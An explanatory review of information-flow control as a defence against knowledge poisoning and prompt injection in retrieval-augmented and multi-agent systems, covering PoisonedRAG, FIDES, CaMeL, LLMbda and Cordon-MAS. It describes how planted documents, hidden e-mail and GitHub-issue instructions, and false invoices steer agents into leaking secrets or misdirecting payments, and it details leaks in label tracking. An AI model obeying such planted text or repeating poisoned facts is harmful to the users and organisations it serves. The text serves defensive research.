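# Information-flow control against knowledge poisoning in retrieval-augmented generation and multi-agent systems

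## Poisoned documents, trust labels and the rules for combining them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system fetches documents from a collection and gives them to a language model, which uses them to answer a question. The documents may be encyclopedia articles, company files or pages from the open web, and they let the model use facts that its training did not include. In a knowledge poisoning attack, an attacker plants documents in the collection so that the system retrieves them and gives the attacker's false answer.

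Information-flow control is a computer security technique from the 1970s that labels data and uses the labels to restrict where the data, and anything derived from it, may go. The main concern then was leaked secrets, but a version for unreliable data soon followed. Researchers now apply the technique to language models that read outside text. These include agents, which can call tools such as e-mail or a payment service, and systems in which several agents pass findings to one another.

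### From document to answer

Before anyone asks a RAG system a question, its operator gathers documents and cuts them into short chunks. This phase is called ingestion. For each chunk, the system typically stores an embedding, a list of numbers computed so that texts on similar subjects get similar numbers. In *Confundo*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tuned a test system as a practitioner would and arrived at chunks of 128 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one.

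A retriever computes an embedding of the question, compares it with the stored embeddings and picks the closest chunks. Retrieving three chunks worked best in the same test system. Some systems then run a reranker, another model that reorders the chunks by relevance. The software puts the chunks and the question in a prompt, and the language model writes its answer from them.

None of these steps depends on who wrote a chunk. The similarity score measures how close a chunk's subject is to the question's, so a false passage about a drug can score as high as a true one. An outsider therefore needs only a way to get text into the collection, not access to the model or to the user's question. Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, list the likely routes: editing Wikipedia, posting fake news, hosting a malicious website, or, for a company's private collection, getting help from an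 insider. The attack needs only a few documents, and they cite an earlier, conservative estimate that an attacker could edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's.

### Knowledge poisoning in practice

Zou and colleagues presented the first knowledge-poisoning attack on RAG. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, and can add a few texts to the collection but can't read it or query the language model. Each text must resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to select it, and must lead the model to the false answer when it is the model's only context. These requirements can conflict, because a text that only repeats the question ranks high but contains no answer. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for each requirement.

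The attack success rate is the share of attacked questions on which the system gives the attacker's answer. On the Natural Questions benchmark, the rate was 97% with five poisoned texts per question in a collection of 2,681,468 clean ones. None of the five other attacks tested for comparison reached 70%.

Those results come from models that are now old, such as GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. In *TRIS*, Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) reran the attack on three question sets. It succeeded 64% to 87% of the time, and the share of correct answers fell from 74–82% to 13–33%. This confirms that the attack reproduces, but they used GPT-3.5-turbo, which is older than the attack, so their figures are weak evidence about current models.

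Five texts on one question can also look like agreement between sources, but an attack can work with just one. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) limited the attacker to one text per question and still reported better results than earlier attacks.

Hu and colleagues doubted the early numbers for a different reason. Researchers had often tested on documents too short to be chunked and asked the exact question the attacker had prepared for. In a working system, a chunk boundary may split the planted text, and users word their questions as they like. The earlier attacks were much less effective under those conditions. Rewording the question alone reduced their success by a further 40–50%.

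The researchers then trained an attack for these conditions. They fine-tuned a small language model to write the planted text, rewarding it for results against a simulated RAG system. The reward rose when the retriever selected the text and when the simulated answer matched what the attacker wanted. It also depended on whether the text read fluently, still worked with reworded questions, and had one half that still worked after a random cut. One planted text, about 31 words long on average, then achieved 88% success on a set of questions about the Harry Potter books, with Llama 3 8B writing the answers. The best earlier attack reached 54%.

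Common countermeasures reduced this figure only a little. It was 78% with reranking, 81% with the question paraphrased before retrieval, 76% with the retrieved chunks paraphrased, and 73% with both paraphrased. A filter for odd-looking text would probably miss the planted texts, because they scored as more predictable than the genuine documents on the usual statistical measure. When the researchers removed the training for rewording and chunking, success fell to 59%, which suggests that the robustness came from that training rather than from the method in general. *Cordon-MAS* (2026), a paper on defending RAG through information-flow control, identifies the attack's ability to survive the whole pipeline as what makes it dangerous.

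These rates have two limitations. The answering models were mostly small, and the best-known commercial one, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has since had successors. More importantly, the experiments begin with the planted text already in the collection, so they don't measure how often an outsider succeeds in planting it.

### Text that gives orders and text that states a falsehood

Planted text can do harm in two ways, which call for different defences. Prompt injection hides instructions in data so that a model obeys them as if they came from its user. For example, a web page might contain a line directing the model to forward the user's files to a stranger. In plain knowledge poisoning, the planted text encodes "a false fact, not an instruction", as Munir and colleagues say of their own payloads.

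Instructions to the model are out of place in a document, so a designer can bar the model from following them or run a detector that looks for them. Zou and colleagues cite earlier studies in which detectors caught injected instructions at a very high rate with few false alarms, and they count this as a reason for an attacker to prefer false statements. A wrong dosage has the same grammar as a right one, and a model that never obeys documents will still repeat it because the system is built to use what documents state.

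False content can also do harm outside question answering. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that fetches a supplier's invoice on Monday and pays it on Tuesday. The invoice contains the attacker's account number. Even if the agent ignores every instruction in the invoice and carries out only the steps its user wanted, the money goes to the attacker.

One document can also cause both harms. The example invoice contains a malicious instruction as well as the false account number, and some poisoning attacks plant passages that contain commands. The harms differ in what the text does to the system, and a defence that stops one may not stop the other.

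### More attacks than defences at the source

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, selected 135 works made public between May 2020 and April 2026: 64 mainly on attacks, 56 on defences and 15 on evaluation. They sorted each attack by where it enters the pipeline and each defence by where it intervenes. Of the attacks, 42 enter through the stored knowledge, before any retrieval; a few of these plant records in an agent's memory rather than in a document collection. Only four defences intervene there, and two of those act after a bad answer has been produced, by tracing it back to the passage responsible.

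The remaining defences act at retrieval (12), after retrieval (21) or on access and privacy (19). Many of those at or after retrieval assume that poisoned text looks anomalous, has weak support or is easy to separate from good text. Fluent planted text that fits its surroundings undermines those assumptions, and Xu and colleagues list this problem as one of three gaps in the field.

Thirty-one attacks target more than a fixed list of questions or records, for instance every future question about some company. Only two defences address such broad attacks, and both protect private data. No defence in the sample was built mainly to stop false answers to questions that nobody has listed in advance. Few defences were tested against an attacker who knew how they worked.

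The counts need some caution because a language model screened the works and experts then chose 132 of the 552 eligible ones, so the proportions partly reflect the experts' choices. Still, selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 42 to four. The survey recommends basing defences on provenance (the record of where a document came from and who could have changed it), on behaviour across many questions, or on the causal influence of a passage, rather than on how the passage looks. Information-flow control fits that advice because its rules depend on where data came from rather than its wording.

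### Labels and joins

*A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) defines a mathematical model of information-flow control. The model has objects that hold data, such as files or variables, and processes that move data between them. Each object has a security class, which later work usually calls a label. The flow relation A → B means that data of class A may flow into class B. The combining operator ⊕ gives the class of anything computed from two inputs. A system is secure if no sequence of operations can cause a flow that the relation forbids.

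Denning showed that under a few natural assumptions the classes form a lattice. This is an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, the lowest element at or above both. The operator ⊕ computes this bound, called the join. Combining data with something harmless must not remove the restrictions on it. If a program may not copy *a* into *c*, it must not be free to store *a + b* in *c* either, because setting *b* to zero turns the sum into a copy. The flow relation is also transitive, which means that a chain of permitted steps is itself permitted, so a system can check each step alone.

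For trust, two labels are enough to start with. An integrity label marks how far a piece of data can be trusted, here simply as trusted or untrusted. Trusted data may flow anywhere, while untrusted data may not flow into a place reserved for trusted data. The join then works as follows:

- trusted ⊕ trusted = trusted
- trusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted
- untrusted ⊕ untrusted = untrusted

Data that combines several sources is only as trusted as the least trusted of them. Taint tracking carries an input's label over to everything computed from it, and data derived from any untrusted input is called tainted. Denning describes an early design by J. S. Fenton, an abstract machine whose memory locations have tags that it checks as it runs.

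Data can affect a result without being copied into it. For example, suppose a program runs "if a = 0 then b := 0", where *b* starts out as some other number. Anyone who looks at *b* afterwards learns whether *a* was zero, even if the assignment never happened. Denning calls this an implicit flow, and calls copying an explicit flow. Fenton's machine handled implicit flows by also labelling the program's current position, so that whatever happened inside an "if" inherited the condition's label. The same problem arises when an agent reads a web page and then decides whether to act, because the page influences the action even when none of its words appear in it.

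### Biba's integrity rules

Denning's main examples concerned secrecy. K. J. Biba worked out the counterpart for trust in MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977). The report lists "the supplying of false data" as one way a program can subvert another, and compares such indirect sabotage to poison secretly put in food. Biba ranked programs and data by integrity level, with the most trusted at the top, and proposed three policies. All three forbid a program to change data ranked above it, but they differ on what it may read.

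| Policy | What a program may read | What happens when it reads less trusted data |
|---|---|---|
| Low-water mark | Anything | Its own level drops to the level of that data |
| Strict integrity | Only data at or above its own level | The system refuses the read |
| Ring | Anything | Its level stays the same, and it must validate the data itself |

"The Biba model" usually means strict integrity. It blocks indirect sabotage, and the MITRE report proves that it never lets data move from a lower level to a higher one, through any number of programs. However, it also prevents trusted programs from reading much of the data. The low-water mark gives the same guarantee and lets programs read freely, but the report acknowledges its "rather disagreeable behavior". A program can read one bad file and lose the right to modify the data it needs, and only a restart restores that right. If the levels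 of data may fall too, careless use eventually lowers everything to the lowest level present. The report also describes a variant that works as an audit form of taint tracking, blocking nothing and only recording, for each object, the least trusted information that could have reached it.

The designer of a RAG system faces the same choices. A model that reads every retrieved document and has to sort true from false by itself works under the ring policy. Keeping raw documents away from the model that writes the answer is close to strict integrity. Letting an agent read any document and then withdrawing its permissions is the low-water mark policy.

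A record with a trusted label may still be false, for example because an employee mistyped it. In the MITRE report, integrity means keeping to a standard, whatever the quality of that standard. Programs can also introduce errors of their own. Purdue University's lecture notes *Access Control* explain that a program cannot leak a secret it has never read, but it can introduce bad data without reading any. Language models, for instance, sometimes invent facts. If a model does this while answering only from trusted documents, the join still gives the answer a trusted label, which is too generous.

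### Non-interference and its exceptions

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines the goal that rules about labels serve. One group of users does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does affects what the second group sees. The formal test compares the second group's output from a sequence of commands with its output when the first group's commands are deleted. If the two outputs match for every possible sequence, the first group does not interfere.

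For planted documents, the test compares two runs of the system, one with the outsider's documents and one without. Full non-interference requires identical results. A useful RAG system can meet that standard for selected actions but not for its answers, because the documents are meant to change the answers.

Goguen and Meseguer also allowed for exceptions through conditional non-interference, which bans influence only while a stated condition holds. This covers declassification, the deliberate release of secret data. They wanted a precise rule for each exception and objected to the usual alternative, a "trusted process" that may break the policy freely. Endorsement, the counterpart for integrity, deliberately raises the trust label of data after some check. A weak check undoes the protection, since everything downstream treats the endorsed data as trusted.

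### Example: a payment with one untrusted input

Suppose a firm's agent has to pay a supplier. The amount due is in the firm's ledger, which only accounts staff can change, so the amount has the label "trusted". The agent finds the account number on a web page, which anyone might have written, so the number has the label "untrusted". The agent combines the two into a payment order.

The order's label is trusted ⊕ untrusted, which is untrusted. Sending money is a consequential action, meaning one with significant effects that the policy allows only for trusted inputs. The software around the model compares the order's label with the policy and refuses the payment. It doesn't check whether the account number is right, so it would refuse the payment even if the page were accurate.

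If the ledger also holds an account number for the supplier, the agent can use that one, so that every input is trusted. Otherwise, an employee can call the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the account. This confirmation is an endorsement, which makes the account number trusted, so the join is also trusted and the payment goes through.

Suppose instead that the amount and the account number both come from the ledger, but the agent decides to pay today because a web page described the bill as overdue. A check on the order's contents finds nothing wrong, but the page determined whether the payment happened. This is an implicit flow, and the two-run test detects it because no payment takes place when the page is deleted. To catch it, the system must also label the decision to pay, by joining the labels of everything that went into that decision.

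A system that only answers questions takes no actions, such as payments, that a policy could block. If its documents come from the open web, the join labels every answer drawn from them as untrusted, whether or not an attacker influenced it. The operator can show these answers with a warning, withhold them, or endorse some of them after a check. The value of endorsement depends on finding a check that rejects false text even when it is well written.

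## Checking labels before an agent acts

In the payment example, ordinary software blocked the transfer because of a label, so no model had to detect anything odd about the web page. Several research groups have built agents that work this way. A program outside the language model records where each piece of data came from and, before every action, checks whether data from that source is allowed to influence the action.

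An attacker can reword malicious text until it gets past a filter, but a rule based on the text's origin still holds, because rewording an e-mail doesn't change who sent it. Wu, Cecchetti and Xiao (2024) argue in *System-Level Defense against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that such a rule also still works if the model is replaced, because it treats the model as a black box that any untrusted text might take over.

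Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives the rule of thumb that an attacker can use injected text to make an agent do anything it can do for its user. Operators often respond by asking the user to approve every important step, but people tire of the prompts and stop reading them. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) points out that, with labels, the software needs to ask only when it can't show that a step complies with the policy.

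### How FIDES tracks labels

Costa, Köpf and colleagues developed FIDES, the best-documented system of this kind, at Microsoft and describe it in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025). Its central part is the planner, the software that decides at each turn whether to query the model, call a tool or reply to the user. The planner keeps the conversation as a list of messages made up of the user's request, the model's tool calls and the tools' results. Costa and colleagues assume that the user, the model and the tools' code can be trusted, but that an attacker can alter what the tools read, such as e-mails and web pages.

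Every message has a label with two parts, one for integrity and one for confidentiality (who may read the data). FIDES then works as follows:

1. The user's request starts out as trusted. Each tool labels what it returns, either as a whole or field by field, so an e-mail's system-generated timestamp can count as trusted while its body doesn't.
2. When the planner queries the model, the model's output gets the join of the labels of everything in the prompt. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of a prompt a language model used, so FIDES assumes that it used all of them.
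3. When a tool runs, its result gets the join of the labels of the call, of the arguments and of all stored data that the tool may have read.
4. Before a tool runs, a policy engine compares the labels with the policy for that tool. If they don't comply, the tool doesn't run.

Costa and colleagues give two basic policies. The first allows a consequential action only if both the decision to call the tool and the arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave the system only if every recipient has permission to read it. This second policy limits what a successful injection can leak, but doesn't stop the injection itself.

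Step 2 makes the labels safe but restrictive. As with Biba's low-water mark, an agent that reads one web page cannot take consequential actions for the rest of the run. *Sightline* (2026) describes a less restrictive method that estimates which inputs flowed into a tool call and keeps only their labels. With these reduced labels, a FIDES-style policy still blocked all 34 attack calls. However, 34 calls are too few to rule out a miss rate of several percent, and the labels now depend on an estimate that can be wrong.

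### Variables and the quarantined model

FIDES mostly avoids the problem by keeping untrusted text out of the conversation. The planner leaves trusted tool results visible to the model, but if a result would lower the conversation's trust label, the planner stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the software fills in the contents when it makes the call.

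When a task requires reading the text, the planner can inspect the variable, which puts its contents into the conversation and taints everything after it. It can also send the variable to a quarantined model, which reads untrusted text but has no tools. The quarantined model's output goes into a new variable, also labeled "untrusted". The programmer Simon Willison proposed this division of work, the "dual LLM" pattern, in 2023. FIDES can also restrict the output to a narrow type, such as yes or no, and let a policy treat such values more leniently.

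Kolluri and colleagues added a third option to FIDES, in which the agent asks the user to endorse the contents before the agent reads them. Suppose an e-mail lists ten jobs that each require a consequential action. If the agent reads the e-mail without endorsement, the user has to approve ten separate calls. Endorsing the e-mail first makes its label trusted, so the agent can do all ten. But this protects against poisoning only if the user judges the contents correctly, and a user who asks a factual question usually can't tell whether a document's answer is false.

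### Example: summarising e-mails

In one of Costa and colleagues' tasks, an agent summarises the top three e-mails in a mailbox and sends the summary to someone on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The policy allows a message only if the model's decision to send it was based on trusted data.

A basic planner calls the e-mail tool and puts the results straight into the conversation. Strangers can write e-mails, so the whole conversation is then labeled untrusted. The model writes a summary and proposes to send it. The proposal inherits that label, and the policy engine blocks it even if all three e-mails are harmless.

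With variables and a quarantined model, the task takes three calls:

1. The planner calls the e-mail tool. The e-mails go into a variable, and the conversation stays trusted.
2. The planner asks the quarantined model to summarise that variable. The summary goes into a second variable, with the label "untrusted".
3. The planner calls the messaging tool with the recipient from the user's request and the name of the second variable.

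The decision to send and the choice of recipient depend only on the user's request, so they are trusted. The message body is untrusted, but this policy doesn't restrict it, so the engine allows the call. An instruction in one of the e-mails to forward the mailbox to a stranger has no effect, because the only model that read it has no tools.

The summary has no such protection. Costa and colleagues note that an e-mail could instruct the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. A false sales figure in an e-mail could reach the summary without any instruction, since an accurate summary would repeat it. A stricter policy could require a trusted message body as well, but then the agent could never send a summary of untrusted e-mails.

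### Results on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. They paired each task with every attack goal from the same environment and used injected instructions that name the agent's tools. The table gives the number of successful injections after the researchers removed cases that the benchmark scored incorrectly or that they considered harmless.

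| Planner | Without policy checks | With policy checks |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 152 | 0 |
| Variables only, no inspection | 0 | 0 |
| FIDES | 21 | 0 |

The best probabilistic defence in the comparison, which asks a model at the start to remove tools the task doesn't need, let 20 injections through. FIDES without its checks did about as well, because nothing stopped the planner from opening a variable and continuing. With the checks on, no injection succeeded, but the agent completed fewer user tasks.

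Zero successful attacks means more for this kind of defence than for a filter, because rewording an attack wouldn't change the labels. But the result depends on the labels being correct. The researchers ensured this by marking a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark targeted it, whereas an operator has no list of the fields that attackers will target. The experiment therefore shows that the checks work when the labels are correct, but it doesn't show how often developers would label their data correctly.

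Later tests suggest that much of the protection comes from planning actions before reading the data. In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) examined the 144 task-attack combinations in AgentDojo's banking environment. In 97 of them, the attack needed a tool call or file read that would not appear in a plan written for the user's task, so an agent that plans first generally resists it without checking any labels. The other 47 combinations are a better test of label checks.

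### Fixing the plan before reading the data

Wu and colleagues built an earlier system, f-secure, on the same separation. Its planner receives only trusted data, while a separate executor carries out each step and may read any data. A security monitor between them withholds untrusted results from the planner. If a user asks for an alert whenever a budget in the e-mails exceeds $1,000, the planner can read e-mails from colleagues but not one from a stranger.

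The researchers proved a form of non-interference for the plan. Let *q* be the user's request, π a sequence of steps, and *Q*₁ and *Q*₂ two sets of data that agree on everything trusted. Then

Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₁] = Pr[π | *q*, *Q*₂].

An outsider's text therefore can't make any sequence of steps more or less likely. Costa and colleagues object that the working implementation does not satisfy the theorem, because it lets untrusted data influence plans indirectly.

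Wu and colleagues wrote that integrity has two meanings for natural-language text: that the text is correct, and that it contains nothing that could trigger a malicious action. Their theorem covers only the second. They set aside the first, saying that earlier research had studied it at length, but that research asked whether programs compute and modify data properly, not whether a stranger's statement is true. Knowledge poisoning concerns the correctness of text, so the theorem does not cover it.

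*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) presents CaMeL, in which one model turns the user's request into a plan, written as a program, before it sees any outside data. While the program runs, a quarantined model extracts values from untrusted text, and an interpreter tracks labels and checks each tool call. According to Kolluri and colleagues, the main difference from FIDES is that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES may inspect a result and give up some permissions.

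Garby and colleagues reran CaMeL on the banking tasks with two recent models. Attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed attack runs with CaMeL's policy checks off, and in none of 588 with them on. The label checks stopped the few attacks in this benchmark that the fixed plan had not already stopped.

They also found two leaks in CaMeL's tracking. The first is Denning's implicit flow. CaMeL updates a variable's label only on the branch that the program takes, so a program can leave a flag unchanged when a bank balance is high and then send an e-mail that depends on the flag. The unchanged flag reveals that the balance is high but still has a public label. The second is in the loop that restarts a failed program. The interpreter doesn't track that loop, and each restart reveals one bit, namely whether a policy blocked the last attempt. With enough restarts, an attacker can recover a whole secret.

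In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) avoid the untracked loop by writing the entire agent, including its retries, in one typed programming language. The model writes a program, and if the program breaks the policy, a type checker rejects it before it runs. In their main example, an agent compiles a bibliography from DBLP, a database of computer science papers. The function that writes to the file accepts only entries of a "trusted" type, and only the function that fetches entries from DBLP can create that type. The agent can sort and filter the entries but can't make one up. The type guarantees only where an entry came from, so a mistake in DBLP would pass the check.

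### Non-interference for programs that call a language model

Garby and colleagues responded to the leaks with the LLMbda calculus, a small programming language for agents. Each value and each conversation with a model has a label. A conversation's label is the join of the labels of all messages sent in it, and any code the model writes runs under that label. A program can copy a conversation, use the copy and discard it, so the programmer can set up a quarantined model, though the language doesn't require one.

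They proved a non-interference theorem for every program in the language. Classical non-interference compares two outputs, but a language model can give different outputs from the same input, so the theorem compares probabilities. Consider two runs that differ only in their untrusted data, and an observer who sees only trusted results. Let μ(*x*) and ν(*x*) be the probabilities that this observer sees outcome *x* in the first and second run. Each set of probabilities may add up to less than 1, because a run may never finish or may stop at a failed check. The theorem states that some ω exists with

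μ(*x*) ≤ ω(*x*) and ν(*x*) ≤ ω(*x*) for every *x*, and Σ ω(*x*) ≤ 1.

If both runs always finish, μ and ν each sum to 1 and must therefore be equal, so untrusted data has no effect on trusted results. Otherwise, the distance between μ and ν, ½ Σ |μ(*x*) − ν(*x*)|, is at most the average of the two runs' probabilities of not finishing. For example, if each run fails to finish 10% of the time, the distance is at most 0.1.

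The proofs are machine-checked and also cover the interpreter that calls the model. The guarantee is stronger than those of FIDES and CaMeL because it includes implicit flows and programs that the model writes as it goes. It does not restrict results labeled untrusted, so a planted document can change such a result in any way, including from true to false, without violating the theorem.

The theorem also allows for endorsement, which is an explicit instruction in the language. Endorsing data removes the integrity guarantee for that data but keeps the guarantee for secrets. Garby and colleagues built an agent in the language and let its planner write endorsements into the program before reading any outside data. On the banking tasks, attacks succeeded in 2 of 1,296 runs across three models. In both, the user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment described in it, and the attacker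 had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Without endorsement, the agent blocked the attack but also couldn't perform the legitimate version of the task.

### Release in Microsoft's Agent Framework

FIDES has moved from research into an experimental product. In May 2026 Microsoft added it to Agent Framework, its software library for building agents. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) illustrates it with an agent that sorts bug reports on the code-hosting site GitHub. A malicious report contains instructions for the agent to open a file of passwords and post the contents as a public comment.

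The tool that fetches the report labels it as untrusted. If the model reads the report and follows its instructions, it may open the password file, but it can't post the contents because they are labeled "private" and the comment tool accepts only public data. If the report had contained an instruction to overwrite a file instead, the writing tool would have rejected the call because the conversation contained untrusted text. In either case, the developer can have the software ask a person for approval. By default, the framework also hides untrusted results in variables, so the main model never reads the report.

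Developers have to label their own data sources, and the framework treats the output of an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label a document search tool, the framework would therefore trust every web page it retrieves. Microsoft lists this among the current limitations and has asked developers whether the default should be stricter.

Microsoft and GitHub have also added labels to GitHub's tool server and experimental checks to its command-line coding agent. The server marks files from public repositories as untrusted and those from private repositories as trusted. This is a reasonable first approximation, but if an employee copies a false claim from the web into a private repository, the server marks the file containing it as trusted.

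### Influence through the agent's choices

FIDES's formal guarantee covers explicit flows but not what someone could infer from the agent's steps. Costa and colleagues rejected full non-interference as too restrictive because it would rule out almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret. Their proof concerns secrets, but tracking whether data can be trusted has a similar gap.

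One of their examples shows how the gap can arise. A user asks the agent to find the Slack channel with the fewest messages and add a colleague, Alice, to it. The planner hides the channel names and messages in variables, but it can still see how many messages each list contains. It picks an empty channel and adds Alice. Anyone able to post a few messages there could have changed the choice, and the check would still have passed because no untrusted text had entered the conversation.

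FIDES catches the more obvious case, in which the model reads an untrusted page and then decides to act, because the decision inherits the conversation's label. An attacker can still influence the agent through the number of results, their order or whether a step failed, but can do less with these than with free text.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this influence as part of a value's provenance. If a stranger's bug report led the model to choose a tool, the choice counts as untrusted, even if the tool's name came from a trusted list. The system also checks each field of a tool call separately. The log from a failed software build may supply the path of the broken file, after validation, but it can't select the tool or mark a change as approved. In 400 test runs on code repositories, the system let no unauthorised action through and completed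 231 tasks safely.

Separate checks for each field matter when the attacker supplies a false fact instead of a command. In the AgentDojo experiments, FIDES's policy for sending money checked only the label on the decision to call the payment tool, not the labels on the arguments. This policy would let through the false invoice that Girrens and Wang describe. If the user says "pay this invoice", the decision is trusted, so the check succeeds even though the quarantined model has copied the attacker's account number into a variable that the planner passes to the payment tool. A stricter policy that also requires trusted arguments would stop the payment, so an operator who relies on label checks against false data needs to know which policy is in force.

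### When the answer is the target

FIDES treats replies to the user as inconsequential by default, so it applies no policy to them. This is sensible for an assistant whose main risk is leaking a file or making an unwanted payment, but in question answering the attacker's goal is to change the reply.

Suppose a user asks a FIDES agent for the maximum dose of a drug, and the retrieved pages include a planted page with a false figure. The planner calls the search tool and stores the pages in a variable. The quarantined model reads them and writes an answer, which the planner returns to the user. Every step complies with the policy. Whether the user gets the false figure depends only on how the quarantined model weighs the pages, as it would in a RAG system with no labels.

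AgentDojo contains a small attack of this type, in which planted text tells the agent to recommend a particular destination as "incredibly gorgeous". Costa and colleagues didn't count it as an injection, and they write, "We do not protect against such attacks". They point out that the text keeps its untrusted label, so an interface could mark or block it, but they expect blocking could make the agent much less useful.

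CaMeL's evaluation also recorded some successful attacks, two according to Garby and colleagues. In one, a document directed a payment, a case that CaMeL's designers place outside their threat model. In the other, the agent quoted hotel reviews word for word, and the benchmark counted this as an attack because the planted phrase appeared in the output. This is arguably a scoring error for an agent that books hotels, but repeating a planted review is itself harmful when the system's purpose is to tell people which hotel is good.

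Qu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity*, give the missing property a name, judgment integrity. Let *J*(*q*, *d*) be the agent's decision on request *q* after reading data *d*, and let δ be an addition to the data that doesn't change the correct answer. Judgment integrity requires

*J*(*q*, *d* ⊕ δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*),

where ⊕ here means adding text, not joining labels. Their example is an agent that reviews scientific papers and gives a higher score because a paper describes itself as widely admired. The agent makes no unauthorised tool call, so a label check has nothing to block. Qu and colleagues rate CaMeL as fully enforcing the rules on instructions and data flow, and as providing no judgment integrity.

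The property is also harder to apply to false facts than to flattery. A reviewer can ignore self-praise because it isn't evidence about the paper's quality. A planted page about a drug looks like evidence, and a careful reader with no other source might reasonably believe it. The system would need some way to detect that the page was false before it could determine that the page shouldn't affect the answer.

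Consistent with this limit, Microsoft recommends FIDES for agents that have privileged tools and read outside content, and ordinary tool-calling where "the worst case is a wrong answer, not a wrong action". Labels can still help if the answer goes to another program, which can refuse to make a payment or change a record based on an answer labeled untrusted.

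## Keeping raw documents away from the agent that writes the answer

In a FIDES agent, the same quarantined model reads the retrieved pages and writes the answer. *Cordon-MAS*, released in May 2026, divides this work. One model reads the documents and lists the claims they make, a second compares those claims with each other, and the model that writes the answer receives only the claims that pass this comparison. Its rule, the Cordon Principle, is that no agent able to write the final answer may read untrusted natural-language text.

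The rule keeps raw documents away from the agent that writes the answer because a model can notice that its documents contradict each other and still repeat the false one. This is called the monitoring-control gap. Many attacks still succeeded when the only defense was instructing a single model to look for contradictions.

### Four agents with different access

Cordon-MAS runs after retrieval and assumes that some of the retrieved documents are planted. It has four agents, each a language model with its own prompt.

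| Agent | Reads | Produces |
|---|---|---|
| Extractor | The question and the retrieved documents | Claim cards |
| Auditor | The claim cards | A risk rating for each claim |
| Gate | The question and the certified claims | A verdict: answerable, insufficient or conflicting |
| Synthesizer | The question and the certified claims, if the Gate allows an answer | The answer |

A claim card is a structured record of one factual assertion from a document, with its source. For example, the Extractor turns "Research demonstrates Coltsfoot supports sleep" into a card with the entity "Coltsfoot", the relation "supports" and the object "sleep". The card omits the appeal to research but keeps the claim, because the Extractor records what a document asserts without judging whether it is true.

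The design has three invariants, conditions that must hold in every run:

1. **Dirty-read isolation:** the Synthesizer never receives the text of a document.
2. **Claim-only communication:** the agents pass each other claim cards instead of free-form text.
3. **Certified synthesis:** a claim reaches the Synthesizer only if the Extractor has recorded it, the Auditor has certified it and the Gate has declared the question answerable.

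An operator can check all three from a log of what each agent received. The first two resemble the label rules in FIDES because they concern only where data goes. The third also depends on a language model's judgement. A card made from an untrusted document is untrusted, so the Auditor's certification is an endorsement. Biba's strict integrity policy would keep every such card from the Synthesizer. Cordon-MAS lets through the cards that the Auditor certifies, so its answers are only as reliable as that certification.

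The researchers also give a theoretical reason for separating the agents instead of relying on a prompt. A language model computes each new token from a weighted mix of the tokens before it. To judge whether a passage is suspicious, the model has to give it some weight, so the passage has some effect on what the model writes. They present this as an informal observation, not a theorem, and it doesn't show that the effect is large enough to change an answer. The same reasoning applies to the Extractor, which reads the planted text and writes the cards that the other agents depend on. Separation therefore keeps planted text from reaching the answering agent directly, but the text can still influence the answer through the cards.

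*TriShieldRAG* (Mohanty, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a competing defence, says that Cordon-MAS's design blocks any attack that needs the answering model to read persuasive raw text. A short false statement may not need persuasive wording, and only the later checks can stop it.

### The risk score

The Auditor is supposed to give each claim *c* a risk score:

R(*c*) = I(*c*) · (1 − S(*c*))

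Support, S, is the fraction of claims from other documents about the same entity that agree with *c*. Two claims agree if they have the same entity, the same or a synonymous relation, and objects that share more than half of their combined words. Influence, I, measures how much the answer changes when the system leaves *c* out, using the similarity between the embeddings of the two answers.

A high score means that a claim changes the answer and has little support elsewhere, which is what one would expect from a single planted document. The Auditor rejects claims that score above 0.65 and certifies those that score 0.45 or less. It treats the ones in between as uncertain and withholds them too, but fewer than 5% of claims fell in this range. These examples show how the formula works:

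| Claim | I | S | R | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decides the answer, no support | 0.9 | 0 | 0.90 | Rejected |
| Decides the answer, 30% of related claims agree | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 | Uncertain |
| Decides the answer, half of related claims agree | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 | Certified |
| Barely affects the answer, no support | 0.4 | 0 | 0.40 | Certified |

Suppose only one document in a collection gives the maximum dose of a new drug. The dose claim has an influence of 0.9 because the answer depends on it, and a support of 0 because no other document mentions the dose. The score is 0.9 × (1 − 0) = 0.9, so the Auditor rejects the claim. It would do the same whether the dose was correct or an attacker had invented it, because the formula includes only influence and support, and the Auditor is instructed not to use its own knowledge.

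The Gate might block the same claim even if the Auditor certified it. The Gate's published prompt requires a verdict of "insufficient" when all the evidence comes from one document, but the researchers' prompt history describes a looser rule, under which a single source leads to a refusal only if the Extractor had low confidence in the claim.

A second document that gives the same dose lowers the score. It raises support, and it reduces influence because removing one card leaves the other in place. This works well for facts that many sources repeat. But an attacker who plants two matching documents also gets a lower score, and the researchers identify such coordinated attacks as the system's main weakness.

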